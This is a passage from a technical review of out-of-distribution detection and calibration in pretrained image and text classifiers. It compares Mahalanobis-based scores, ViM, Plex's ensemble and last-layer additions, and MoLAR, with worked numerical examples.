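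| BERT, frozen | requests to a digital assistant | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | requests to a digital assistant | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| BERT-style DNA network, fine-tuned | bacteria by date of discovery | 55.9% | 72.0% |

Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves mostly features that distinguish the classes, so there is little for the subtraction to remove.

The DNA network is the exception, because its AUROC with plain Mahalanobis distance peaked at 77.5% early in fine-tuning and then fell to 55.9%. Fort and colleagues used example outliers to stop at the peak, and a builder would also need them to know when to stop. When Ren and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the same data, outlier detection with relative Mahalanobis distance improved along with accuracy and then levelled off, so stopping at the end of training was safe.

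### ViM: adding a logit for outliers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, start from the observation that some outliers are easy to identify from the features and hard to identify from the logits, while others are the reverse. Their score combines the two:

1. Find the directions in which the training features vary most. Together these form the principal space.
2. For a new image, measure the length r of the part of its feature vector that lies outside this space, called the residual.
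3. Multiply r by a constant α, chosen so that the average of αr over the training images equals their average maximum logit.
4. Treat αr as the logit of an extra "outlier" class and apply softmax. The probability of the extra class is the outlier score:

$$P(\text{outlier})=\frac{e^{\alpha r}}{e^{\alpha r}+\sum_{k}e^{z_k}}$$

For an image with logits 4, 1 and 0, an extra logit of 2 gives an outlier probability of 11%, and an extra logit of 5 gives 72%.

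ViM assumes that familiar images lie close to the principal space and outliers lie farther from it. An outlier made of familiar features can lie inside the space, where the residual can't distinguish it from a familiar image. This may be why ViM does much better on far outliers than on near ones. Across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, ViM accepted 41.9% of the outliers in the five OpenOOD sets, compared with 52.7% for MSP. On NINCO the gap was smaller, with 54.9% for ViM and 58.9% for MSP, and the maximum logit did as well as ViM.

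### Why feature length misleads Mahalanobis distance

Müller and Hein developed *Mahalanobis++* to explain why Mahalanobis distance works very well on some networks and badly on others. SwinV2-B classifies ImageNet more accurately (87.1%) than a ViT-B/16 (84.5%) trained with "augreg", a carefully tuned combination of image augmentation and regularisation. Yet with Mahalanobis distance, SwinV2-B accepted 58.2% of the NINCO outliers, while the ViT accepted 31.3%.

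Müller and Hein traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features of a class followed a Gaussian distribution in 1,024 dimensions, almost all of them would have nearly the same length, because the squared length adds up many separate contributions and the high and low ones mostly cancel. When they drew artificial features from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B, the lengths were nearly constant. The real features varied far more in length, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails, meaning many more extreme values than a Gaussian produces.

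The assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix also failed. SwinV2-B scored 0.26 and the augreg ViT scored 0.05 on a measure that is zero when every class has exactly the shared variances.

Short feature vectors are the main problem. Classes with long feature vectors tend to vary widely, which inflates the shared variance and makes short vectors seem close to every class. Suppose a class has its mean at (2, 0) and the shared variance is 4 in both directions. An outlier at (0, 1) points in a different direction from the class mean, but its squared distance is only (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25. A member of the class with a long vector, (8, 0), has a squared distance of 36/4 = 9, so the detector would flag it before the outlier.

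Müller and Hein confirmed the effect by stretching and shrinking the features of the NINCO outliers in SwinV2-B while leaving the in-distribution features unchanged. The detector accepted none of the outliers when their features were twice the original length, and all of them when the features were about half that length. It still accepted all of them when the features were all zeros and contained no information about the image.

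This also explains many failed unit tests. A black or single-colour image has little variation, so it produces small activations and a short feature vector. But feature length alone would be a poor outlier score, because in several networks the NINCO photographs had longer features on average than the ImageNet photographs.

The repair is to divide by the length:

1. Divide the feature vector of every training image by its length.
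2. Estimate the class means and the shared covariance matrix from the rescaled vectors.
3. Divide a new image's feature vector by its length, then compute Mahalanobis distance as before.

In the example, rescaling moves the long class member to (1, 0) and leaves the outlier at (0, 1). If the class mean is then (1, 0) and the shared variance is 0.1, the class member's distance is 0 and the outlier's is 20, so the detector flags the outlier first. With real features, rescaling made the distributions closer to Gaussian and lowered SwinV2-B's variance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12.

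### Results on 44 networks

Rescaling lowered the mean FPR95 over the 44 networks from 42.5% to 34.9% on the five OpenOOD sets, and from 53.8% to 42.9% on NINCO. Part of the OpenOOD improvement comes from one ResNet-50 trained with an unusual method, whose FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without that network, the mean still falls by 6.6 points.

| Score | Information used | Mean FPR95, five sets | Mean FPR95, NINCO |
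|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | logits | 52.7% | 58.9% |
| Maximum logit | logits | 49.0% | 55.2% |
| Energy | logits | 53.0% | 58.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | features | 48.9% | 61.5% |
| ViM | both | 41.9% | 54.9% |
| Mahalanobis | features, class labels | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | features, class labels | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | rescaled features, class labels | 34.9% | 42.9% |
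| Relative Mahalanobis++ | rescaled features, class labels | 38.9% | 43.2% |

Rescaling lowered the NINCO result of ConvNeXtV2-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k from 34.6% to 18.4%, the lowest of any network. It also removed every unit-test failure for the CLIP vision transformer mentioned earlier, a SwinV2 that had failed 10 of the 17 tests, and a ConvNeXtV2 that had failed 5.

Mahalanobis++ did worse than the plain version on three of the 44 networks. Two were augreg vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the base size (25.7% before rescaling, 28.3% after) and the large size (21.0% before, 23.9% after). Their features already had regular lengths, so rescaling had nothing to correct and may have removed useful information. This regularity depends on fine-tuning. Rescaling improved another ViT-B/16, fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with different settings, from 54.2% to 38.2%.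 The third network was a ResNet-50, which got worse on far outliers but better on NINCO.

Rescaling also helps on smaller images. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, it improved results for all eight networks tested and lowered the mean FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1%. Outside photography, *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies the rescaled distance to tissue images. The method measures the distance to the predicted class instead of the nearest one, so that each class can have its own threshold.

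The averages in the table don't show how much results differ between networks. ASH, a method that removes or changes some of the features before computing a score, accepted 90.7% of the outliers on average and was close to useless on most transformers. But on the ResNet-50 with the unusual training method, it accepted 40.6%, the best result of any score.

### Whether these scores answer the right question

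Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas cannot fix the main problem with these scores, which is that they don't directly measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based scores measure whether the input's features are far from the training features, and logit-based scores measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. Either can therefore misclassify an input.

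Li and colleagues' simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it does with 95% accuracy. Nothing in this task rewards features that separate cats from dogs. When they used dogs as the outliers, the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54%, barely above guessing.

Logit-based scores fail in two ways. A familiar image can have several correct labels, which lowers the network's confidence. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs showing objects from several classes with the outliers in ImageNet-OOD, these scores had an AUROC of only about 60%. Outliers can also produce confident predictions. On the "striped" class of Textures, the scores did no better than chance, although in some of those errors the network may have correctly recognized zebras.

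To measure how much of the error comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples to separate in-distribution features from outlier features. They treat its remaining error as unavoidable for any feature-based score. With the largest DINOv2 model and ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, the classifier's AUROC was still more than five points below perfect.

Irrelevant directions in feature space caused much of the further gap between this classifier and the best ordinary score. Using the outliers to choose which directions Mahalanobis distance should count raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average over four networks. But the best directions for one outlier set made detection worse on others. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are also meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions, but they use only in-distribution data. On ImageNet-OOD,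 they gave vision transformers little or no improvement over plain Mahalanobis distance.

A one-dimensional example shows why even a perfect model of the training data isn't enough to identify outliers. Suppose in-distribution inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and both types are equally common. Inputs at −2 and 2 are equally rare in the training data, so a score based on that data alone is the same for both. But an input at −2 is about 400 times more likely to be in-distribution than an outlier, while an input at 2 is about seven times more likely to be an outlier. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the outliers.

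Parts of this argument have good replies. The example with dogs depends on a network that has learned only three classes, and Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps. ConvNeXtV2-L also rejects more than 80% of the NINCO outliers with a score that, in theory, measures the wrong thing, so distance can be a useful sign of a new class even though the two are not the same.

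The "unavoidable" error is also less certain than the name suggests. A more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot, and any mislabelled images in ImageNet-OOD would count as errors even when the detector was right. Li and colleagues did not include Mahalanobis++ in their comparison, which removes one source of error without using outliers.

The point about irrelevant directions is harder to answer because which differences matter depends on the outliers, and a score built only from in-distribution data has to rely on assumptions about them. This would lead us to expect failures like the Galápagos fur seals that a strong detector almost always accepted. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well pretraining can separate outliers from in-distribution data. A distance-based score can find most of the outliers that occur in use if the network's features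 already separate them, but changing the formula won't help if they don't.

### Newer scores from 2026

*MaRS* (2026) computes Mahalanobis distance on residuals instead of on the features themselves. The residuals are the part of the features that a simpler description of the in-distribution data doesn't account for. The paper reports better results than Mahalanobis++ in almost all the configurations it tests, including networks with different numbers of features.

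Many transformers end with a normalisation layer that puts the features on a common scale. Taking the features after this layer improved Mahalanobis++ and similar methods but made MaRS worse. MaRS relies on differences in variance between feature directions, and the layer evens out these differences. A fair comparison on a new network should therefore use features from before the layer for MaRS and from after it for Mahalanobis++.

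Another variant, *MahaVar* (2026), uses the variance of an image's Mahalanobis distances to the classes, while the standard score uses only the smallest distance.

### Matching the score to the model

In Müller and Hein's ten pairs, which of the two rescaled distances worked better on NINCO depended largely on pretraining. Relative Mahalanobis++ accepted fewer outliers than Mahalanobis++ for all ten networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone, but Mahalanobis++ did better for eight of the ten pretrained on ImageNet-21k. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning a broadly pretrained network makes the subtraction unnecessary.

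| Model | Score to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned | Mahalanobis++ | better than the relative version on NINCO for 8 of 10 networks |
| Trained on ImageNet-1k alone | relative Mahalanobis++ | better on NINCO for 10 of 10 networks |
| Base or large augreg ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k | plain Mahalanobis | NINCO FPR95 of 31.3% and 24.2%, against 35.7% and 28.9% with rescaling |
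| Fine-tuned CLIP, base size | Mahalanobis++ | NINCO FPR95 of 35.8%, against 49.6% for ViM |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, larger sizes | Mahalanobis++ or ViM | within 1.2 points of each other on NINCO |
| Frozen DINOv2 | nearest neighbours | average FPR95 of 29.3% in Zhao and colleagues' test |
| Other frozen networks, with class labels available | relative Mahalanobis | AUROC 10 to 17 points above the plain version for ViT-B/16, CLIP and BERT |

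When only a classifier's outputs are available, not its features, the maximum logit is a simple improvement on MSP for broadly pretrained networks. It did better than MSP in all ten versions pretrained on ImageNet-21k. GEN, which measures how evenly the class probabilities are spread, had the lowest average FPR95 of the output-only scores, at 43.6% on the five sets and 52.0% on NINCO. It needs only the class probabilities, so it also works when the logits are unavailable.

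## Adding cheap ensembles and new last layers

All the scores above work on an already trained classifier. Another approach is to change the classifier itself so that it is less confident on unfamiliar images, which helps even a simple score such as MSP catch more outliers. The best-known attempt with large pretrained transformers is Plex, which Tran and colleagues built in 2022 using a low-compute form of ensemble and a new last layer. On CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as outliers, these additions raised MSP's AUROC from 92.9% to 95.4%. Using the maximum logit instead of MSP on the unchanged network gave 95.3%.

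### What an ensemble does with an outlier

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that do the same task. According to *BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020), this helps because networks trained with different random seeds reach similar error rates but don't make all the same errors, so averaging cancels some of them. The errors differ because each network starts from different random weights and sees the training images in a different random order.

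The same disagreement can expose outliers. Suppose three CIFAR-100 classifiers are given a photograph of a horse, which isn't a CIFAR-100 class. One gives 90% to camel, the second 90% to cattle and the third 90% to kangaroo, and each splits the remaining 10% equally between the other two animals. The average for each animal is (90 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 33%, so the ensemble's MSP is 33%, compared with 90% for any single network. On a photograph of a camel, all three networks give 90% to camel, so the average is still 90%.

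If all three networks mistake the horse for a camel, averaging their predictions won't correct the error. Networks that start from the same pretrained weights are more likely to share such mistakes. When Tran and colleagues averaged three large vision transformers fine-tuned from one pretrained network, MSP's AUROC on the CIFAR-100 task rose from 92.9% to 94.0%. It rose to 94.6% when they pretrained each network separately.

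An ensemble of three networks needs three times the storage and computation of one. The large vision transformer in Plex has about 325 million parameters, so three copies have nearly a billion. Using the same computation for one bigger network usually works better. In Tran and colleagues' tests, moving up one model size took about four times as much computation, and the larger single network tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones. In Fort and colleagues' tests, an ensemble beat the best single network by only 0.1 points.

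### BatchEnsemble

Wen and colleagues designed BatchEnsemble to get most of the benefit without storing several networks. All members share one weight matrix W in each layer. Member i also has two small vectors of its own, r_i with one number per input and s_i with one number per output. The outer product of the two vectors is a matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the j-th number of r_i times the k-th number of s_i. Multiplying W by this matrix entry by entry gives the member's weights:

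$$W_i=W\circ\left(r_i s_i^{\top}\right)$$

A typical layer in a base-size vision transformer has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so W has 2.36 million weights. Each member adds 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. Four members add 15,360, or 0.65%, while three more copies of the layer would add 300%. The saving is smaller in narrow layers, and in ResNet-32, a small convolutional network, four members add about 10% to the parameters.

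The network never has to build the matrices W_i. For an input vector x, output k of member i is, before the layer's activation function,

$$\sum_j W_{jk}\,r_{ij}\,s_{ik}\,x_j=s_{ik}\sum_j W_{jk}\,(r_{ij}\,x_j)$$

The factor s_ik is the same in every term of the sum, so it can move outside. Each member therefore scales its inputs by r_i, multiplies them by the shared matrix, and scales the outputs by s_i. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) describes the method the same way.

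For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), with r = (1, 2), s = (1, 0.5) and x = (1, 1). Scaling x by r gives (1, 2), multiplying that row vector by the shared matrix W gives (7, 10), and scaling the result by s gives (7, 5). Building the member's matrix first gives rows (1, 1) and (6, 4). Multiplying x by this matrix adds up each column, which also gives (7, 5).

At test time, BatchEnsemble makes one copy of each image per member and runs all the copies through the network in a single batch. It still multiplies by W once per member, so it saves more memory than computation. Wen and colleagues report that a BatchEnsemble of four ran three times as fast as an ordinary ensemble of four, because modern processors handle one large batch efficiently. The speedup would be smaller on a processor already running at full capacity.

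On CIFAR-100, a single convolutional network reached 78.3% accuracy, BatchEnsemble 80.3% and a full ensemble 81.0%, so BatchEnsemble achieved about three quarters of the full ensemble's gain. Wen and colleagues trained BatchEnsemble for 50% more steps than the single network because each member sees only part of each batch, and the longer training may account for some of the improvement. It is unsurprising that the full ensemble was still more accurate, since BatchEnsemble's members can differ only in how strongly they weight each input and output of a layer.

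### A last layer whose doubt grows with distance

An ordinary last layer gives no indication of how reliable its logits are. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) proposes replacing it with an approximate Gaussian process, a model that predicts a bell curve of plausible values at each point. The curve is narrow near the training data and wide far from them. The layer works as follows:

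1. Compute new features φ(x) = cos(A h(x) + b) from the network's features h(x). The matrix A and the vector b are random, and training never changes them.
2. Multiply φ(x) by a learned matrix to get the logits.
3. For every training image, multiply φ by its own transpose to get a matrix, and add up these matrices. The sum, written ΦᵀΦ, records which random features the training images have in common.
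4. For a new image, compute the variance of its logits:

$$v(x)=\phi(x)^{\top}\left(I+\Phi^{\top}\Phi\right)^{-1}\phi(x)$$

The cosines give two images similar values of φ when their feature vectors are close together, and unrelated values when the vectors are far apart.

Suppose there are only two random features and 99 training images, all with φ = (1, 0). The matrix I + ΦᵀΦ then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new image with φ = (1, 0), like the training images, has a variance of 1/100, while one with φ = (0, 1), unlike any of them, has a variance of 1. With a thousand random features, the variance can rise far above 1, but it is bounded because every cosine lies between −1 and 1. A moderately distant outlier and a very distant one may therefore get about the same variance.

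The class probabilities are an average over the plausible logits. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes two ways to compute it, either by drawing many random logits or by a formula that shrinks the logits according to their variance. For a classifier with two classes and a single logit z, the usual formula is

$$p\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-z'}},\qquad z'=\frac{z}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}$$

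An image with a logit of 4 and no variance gets a probability of 0.98. For a second image with the same logit but a variance of 20, the formula divides the logit by 2.98, which gives 1.34 and a probability of 0.79. A threshold of 0.9 would accept the first image and flag the second, although an ordinary last layer would give both the same probability. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) shows that with more than two classes, all the logits of an image have the same variance. The formula therefore divides them all by the same number, and the predicted class doesn't change.

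This only works if outliers are far from the training images in feature space. The original method therefore also constrains the hidden layers during training so that they roughly preserve distances between inputs, as *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains in more detail. Tran and colleagues found this constraint unnecessary for large pretrained networks, whose features already reflected how similar two inputs are in meaning. Pretraining can't guarantee this for every outlier, however. If a new animal's features coincide with a known animal's, the variance stays low.

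*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* reports that the complete method detects outliers as well as an ensemble does, with little more computation than one network needs. It also notes that a single network can't represent the different solutions that separately trained networks reach. The claim that the method matches an ensemble did not hold for large pretrained vision transformers in Tran and colleagues' tests with MSP. On the CIFAR-100 task, the Gaussian-process layer had an AUROC of 92.7%, slightly below the unmodified network's 92.9%, while the ensembles reached 94.0% and 94.6%.

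### A last layer for doubtful labels

Some uncertainty comes from noisy labels rather than distance from the training data. ImageNet has about 100 dog breed classes, and *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) gives them as an example of classes that people often can't tell apart. Some of the labels will be wrong, and collecting more images labeled the same way won't remove the uncertainty. A heteroscedastic layer estimates how noisy each image's label is likely to be ("heteroscedastic" means that the amount of noise varies between inputs).

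The idea is easiest to follow for a network that predicts a number instead of a class. *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) begins with this case. The network predicts both the number and a noise variance σ², and its training loss for one example is

$$\frac{(\text{error})^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

If the error is 3, a predicted variance of 1 gives a loss of 4.5 and a variance of 9 gives 1.6. If the error is 0, the loss is 0 with a variance of 1 and 1.1 with a variance of 9. Predicting a high variance therefore lowers the loss only on examples with large errors. Those examples then have less influence on the rest of the network, which makes it less likely to memorise wrong labels.

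*Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2021) adds Gaussian noise to the logits and lets the network predict the noise's covariance matrix for each image. The matrix can represent confusion between particular classes, such as two similar breeds or two objects that often appear together. The full matrix has about 500,000 distinct entries for 1,000 classes and about 220 million for 21,000 classes, so the network predicts a compressed version. Collier and colleagues report that the layer raised accuracy by 2.6 points on ImageNet-1k, 1.1 points on ImageNet-21k and 1.6 points on JFT.

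This training does not constrain the layer's output for images from new classes, so one would expect the Gaussian-process layer, which responds directly to distance, to detect outliers better.

### Plex on images

Tran and colleagues tested these additions together on large pretrained transformers. They wanted one model that would work well on many tasks without adjusting it for each, including classification, detecting new classes and learning from a few examples. They tested on 40 datasets of images and text. They pretrained vision models with about 22, 87 and 325 million parameters on either ImageNet-21k or JFT, using up to 4 billion images.

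The version for images combines BatchEnsemble with a heteroscedastic last layer. It uses BatchEnsemble only in the last two blocks of the network to keep training fast. The table gives the AUROC with MSP, the paper's standard score. All rows use JFT for pretraining, and all but the last two use the largest model.

| Network | CIFAR-100, outliers from CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1k, outliers from Places |
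|---|---|---|
| No additions | 92.9% | 82.8% |
| Gaussian-process layer, fine-tuning only | 92.7% | 82.4% |
| Heteroscedastic layer, fine-tuning only | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| BatchEnsemble, fine-tuning only | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| BatchEnsemble, pretraining and fine-tuning | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 94.6% | 83.4% |
| Plex, large | 95.4% | 83.1% |
| Plex, base | 90.6% | 80.1% |
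| Plex, small | 86.4% | 77.3% |

On CIFAR-100, the heteroscedastic layer alone raised AUROC by 1.9 points, which is most of the 2.5-point gain from combining it with BatchEnsemble. It isn't obvious why a layer designed for noisy labels should help detect new classes. Near outliers such as horses may fall between similar known classes, where the layer has learned to predict more label noise, but these results don't test this explanation.

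BatchEnsemble helped only when it was part of pretraining. When Tran and colleagues added it to an ordinary pretrained network, keeping that network's weights as the shared weights and starting the small vectors at random, AUROC fell by half a point. The new last layers did just as well when added only at fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 94.8% either way for the heteroscedastic layer and 92.7% for the Gaussian-process layer. Someone with an ordinary pretrained network can therefore use a new last layer but would probably gain little from BatchEnsemble on images. Tran and colleagues have released versions of their models pretrained on public data.

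Model size mattered more than any of the additions. Moving from the small to the large Plex raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 by nine points, and the large network without additions did better than the base-size Plex. Across the models tested, average AUROC for new classes correlated at 0.99 with how well the network fitted its pretraining data.

The gain on ImageNet was only 0.3 points. Changing the pretraining data helped more, since a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k reached 83.8% with no additions. Places is also a poor test of small differences because it contains many mislabelled outliers. There was little room to improve on far outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the AUROC against house numbers rose from 99.6% to 99.7%.

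The choice of pretraining data had an even larger effect before fine-tuning. Tran and colleagues fitted relative Mahalanobis distance to the CIFAR-100 features of their largest frozen networks. The network pretrained on ImageNet-21k separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 91.5%, while the one pretrained on JFT reached only 82.1%, although JFT is far bigger. They suggest this is because ImageNet-21k is closer to the test images. After fine-tuning, the JFT version of Plex did better than the ImageNet-21k version, with 95.4% against 93.4% when both used MSP.

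### A better score removes most of the gain

Plex looks much less useful with scores other than MSP. Tran and colleagues also tried the maximum logit, both forms of Mahalanobis distance, and entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when the probabilities are spread evenly.

| Score | CIFAR-100, no additions | CIFAR-100, Plex | ImageNet-1k, no additions | ImageNet-1k, Plex |
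|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 92.9% | 95.4% | 82.8% | 83.1% |
| Entropy | 94.4% | 96.9% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Maximum logit | 95.3% | see below | 88.0% | see below |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 96.5% | 98.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Mahalanobis | 98.2% | 98.4% | not tested | not tested |

With Mahalanobis distance, the additions improved the result on CIFAR-100 by 0.2 points. On ImageNet, the network without additions reached 88.0% with the maximum logit, above the best result for Plex in the table. Tran and colleagues left out Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet because it takes more computation as the number of classes grows, but Müller and Hein later used it there.

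The published maximum-logit results for Plex are hard to use because they match its MSP results exactly. The same is true of every ensemble and every network with a heteroscedastic layer in that comparison. The software most likely took the largest log-probability, which ranks images exactly as MSP does, instead of the largest raw logit. Tran and colleagues recommend the maximum logit for single networks and entropy for ensembles, but the recommendation for ensembles may result from this substitution.

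### Plex on text

The text version builds on T5, a Google language model that takes text as input and produces text as output. Tran and colleagues started from the public T5 models, so they introduced all the additions during fine-tuning. They combined BatchEnsemble with the Gaussian-process layer instead of the heteroscedastic one.

The in-distribution data were requests to digital assistants, covering about 260 purposes. Far outliers were requests for unrelated services. Near outliers came from the same domains but had purposes missing from the training data. The models had about 250 million parameters, and the score was the entropy of a model's answer.

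| Model | AUROC, far outliers | AUROC, near outliers |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 98.7% | 87.7% |
| Heteroscedastic layer | 98.1% | 85.4% |
| Gaussian-process layer | 99.7% | 88.4% |
| BatchEnsemble | 99.9% | 90.9% |
| BatchEnsemble and Gaussian-process layer (Plex) | 99.7% | 89.0% |
| Ensemble | 99.1% | 88.4% |
| Ensemble with Gaussian-process layers | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.8% | 91.7% |

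These results differ from the image results in almost every respect. BatchEnsemble improved detection of near outliers by 3.2 points without being part of pretraining, and it did better alone than in combination. The heteroscedastic layer, the most useful addition for images, made detection worse. The Gaussian-process layer matched an ordinary ensemble on near outliers and did better on far ones. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with different units switched off at random and averages the answers, had the best result on near outliers, but it requires extra runs.

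Tran and colleagues also published a combined measure for three model sizes, which equals the average of AUROC and AUPR for the models in the table. On near outliers, models without additions got slightly worse as they grew, from 71.0 to 70.6 to 69.2, while Plex improved from 68.9 to 71.6 to 78.1. Plex's additions therefore hurt the smallest model and clearly helped the largest, which has about 880 million parameters. They didn't publish a result for BatchEnsemble alone at the largest size, so its advantage over Plex may not extend to larger models.

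### MoLAR: a classifier built on example images

A newer last layer leaves the pretrained network frozen. Mannix and Bondell (2023), in *A Mixture of Exemplars Approach for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection with Foundation Models*, describe MoLAR, which classifies an image by comparing it with a small number of representative training images, called exemplars:

1. Pass the training images through a frozen DINOv2 and group their features into clusters.
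2. Choose the image closest to the centre of each cluster as an exemplar. Mannix and Bondell used 40 exemplars for CIFAR-10, 400 for CIFAR-100 and 600 for the 200-class subset of ImageNet.
3. Train a small three-layer network on top of DINOv2, so that its output for each image has a high cosine similarity to exemplars of the same class and a low one to the rest.
4. For a new image, divide its similarities to the exemplars by a constant, apply softmax, and add up the results for each class. This gives the class probabilities.
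5. Use the distance to the nearest exemplar, which is one minus the cosine similarity, to detect outliers.

The last step needs no further comparisons, because the classifier has already measured all the similarities. It also keeps information that the probabilities lose. Suppose there are two exemplars, a camel and a bus, and the constant is 0.1. A photograph with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 gets a 99.9% probability of camel. A photograph with similarities of 0.4 and −0.3 gets the same probability, because softmax depends only on the difference between the similarities. The photographs' distances to the nearest exemplar are 0.1 and 0.6, so a threshold on distance can separate them.

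Mannix and Bondell tested the method with the smallest DINOv2 model on the near outliers from OpenOOD. They compared it with the frozen DINOv2 features alone, scored by distance to the nearest training image or the nearest exemplar.

| Method | Images compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 200-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 | all training images | 95.8% | 89.9% | 86.3% |
| Frozen DINOv2 | exemplars | 93.9% | 88.3% | 87.1% |
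| MoLAR | all training images | 95.4% | 94.9% | 90.7% |
| MoLAR | exemplars | 94.4% | 95.5% | 91.4% |
| MoLAR, labels for exemplars only | exemplars | 93.1% | 95.2% | 92.5% |

MoLAR improved AUROC by several points on two of the three datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the frozen network was slightly better. Using only the exemplars had little effect on detection and cut the extra time for the 200-class ImageNet test from 0.75 to 0.002 milliseconds. The version in the last row trained on all the images but had labels for only the exemplars. It did about as well on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which is useful when labelling requires an expert.

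Training a new layer on a frozen network can also make detection worse. CIDER, an earlier method that trains features to form tight clusters around class centres, lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 89.9% to 76.5%. MoLAR's success depends partly on its initialisation. The full method first trains its small network to reproduce which images are neighbours in DINOv2's feature space. With random exemplars and a randomly initialised small network instead, its AUROC was 92.1% on CIFAR-100 and 89.3% on CIFAR-10.

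The comparison probably favours MoLAR because it trains on class labels, while the frozen network's nearest-neighbour score uses none. To show that the extra layer is worthwhile, MoLAR would need to beat relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses labels without training. Mannix and Bondell expect MoLAR to fail on images very unlike DINOv2's pretraining data, and warn that clustering can miss rare classes, leaving those classes with no exemplar.

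### When the additions repay their cost

For someone who only wants to flag outliers with a public image network, a feature-based score should come first because it needs no further training, followed by a larger network if the system can run one. The additions in Plex make more sense when another part of the system uses the probabilities, for example to rank possible diagnoses for a doctor. A distance score can flag an image but doesn't change its probabilities, whereas Plex also lowered the average calibration error.

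The heteroscedastic layer is then the easiest addition to test on images, and it is especially worth testing if people disagree about the labels. It needs only a new fine-tuning run, although it adds two settings to tune and some computation. BatchEnsemble suits teams that do their own pretraining, and it is worth trying on text even for teams that don't. MoLAR suits a builder who has few labels or lacks the resources to fine-tune a large network.

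Tran and colleagues did not include unit tests in their image experiments, which predate NINCO, so a builder should repeat the comparison on suitable outliers, using the same score for both networks. If Plex were scored with Mahalanobis distance and the unmodified network with MSP, the comparison would show a gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, but 5.3 of those points come from the change of score.

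## Why confidence fails far from the training data

When a system gives diagnoses with 90% confidence, about 90% of them should be right. A classifier can meet this standard on familiar images and still fail it on images from new classes, because every diagnosis it can give for them is wrong.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence, meaning its maximum softmax probability, matches its accuracy. Of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of how far a classifier departs from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the test images into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of images. With n_j of the n images in bin j, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, write it as

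$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{n_j}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_j-\mathrm{conf}_j\bigr|$$

Here is an invented test with 100 images and three bins:

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 20 | 60% | 14 (70%) | 10 points |
| 70% to 90% | 30 | 80% | 21 (70%) | 10 points |
| 90% to 100% | 50 | 96% | 45 (90%) | 6 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 6, or 8%. The classifier is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two.

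The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Merging the two lower bins gives one bin of 50 images with an average confidence of 72% and an accuracy of 70%, and the ECE drops to 4% although no prediction has changed. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore also report the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

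A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful either. If ten classes are equally common, a classifier that gives every class a 10% probability for every image is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the classes apart.

### Why new classes break calibration

No prediction can be correct for an image from a new class, so the only calibrated confidence is 0%. Softmax can't produce this value, because its probabilities for K classes add up to 100% and the largest must therefore be at least 1/K. This minimum is 10% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 50% for a classifier that distinguishes two kinds of skin lesion.

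With 1,000 classes, the lowest possible confidence is only 0.1%, but real classifiers are usually far above it. On a set that contains only outliers, accuracy is zero in every bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the average confidence. The digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, so its ECE on those images was also 91%.

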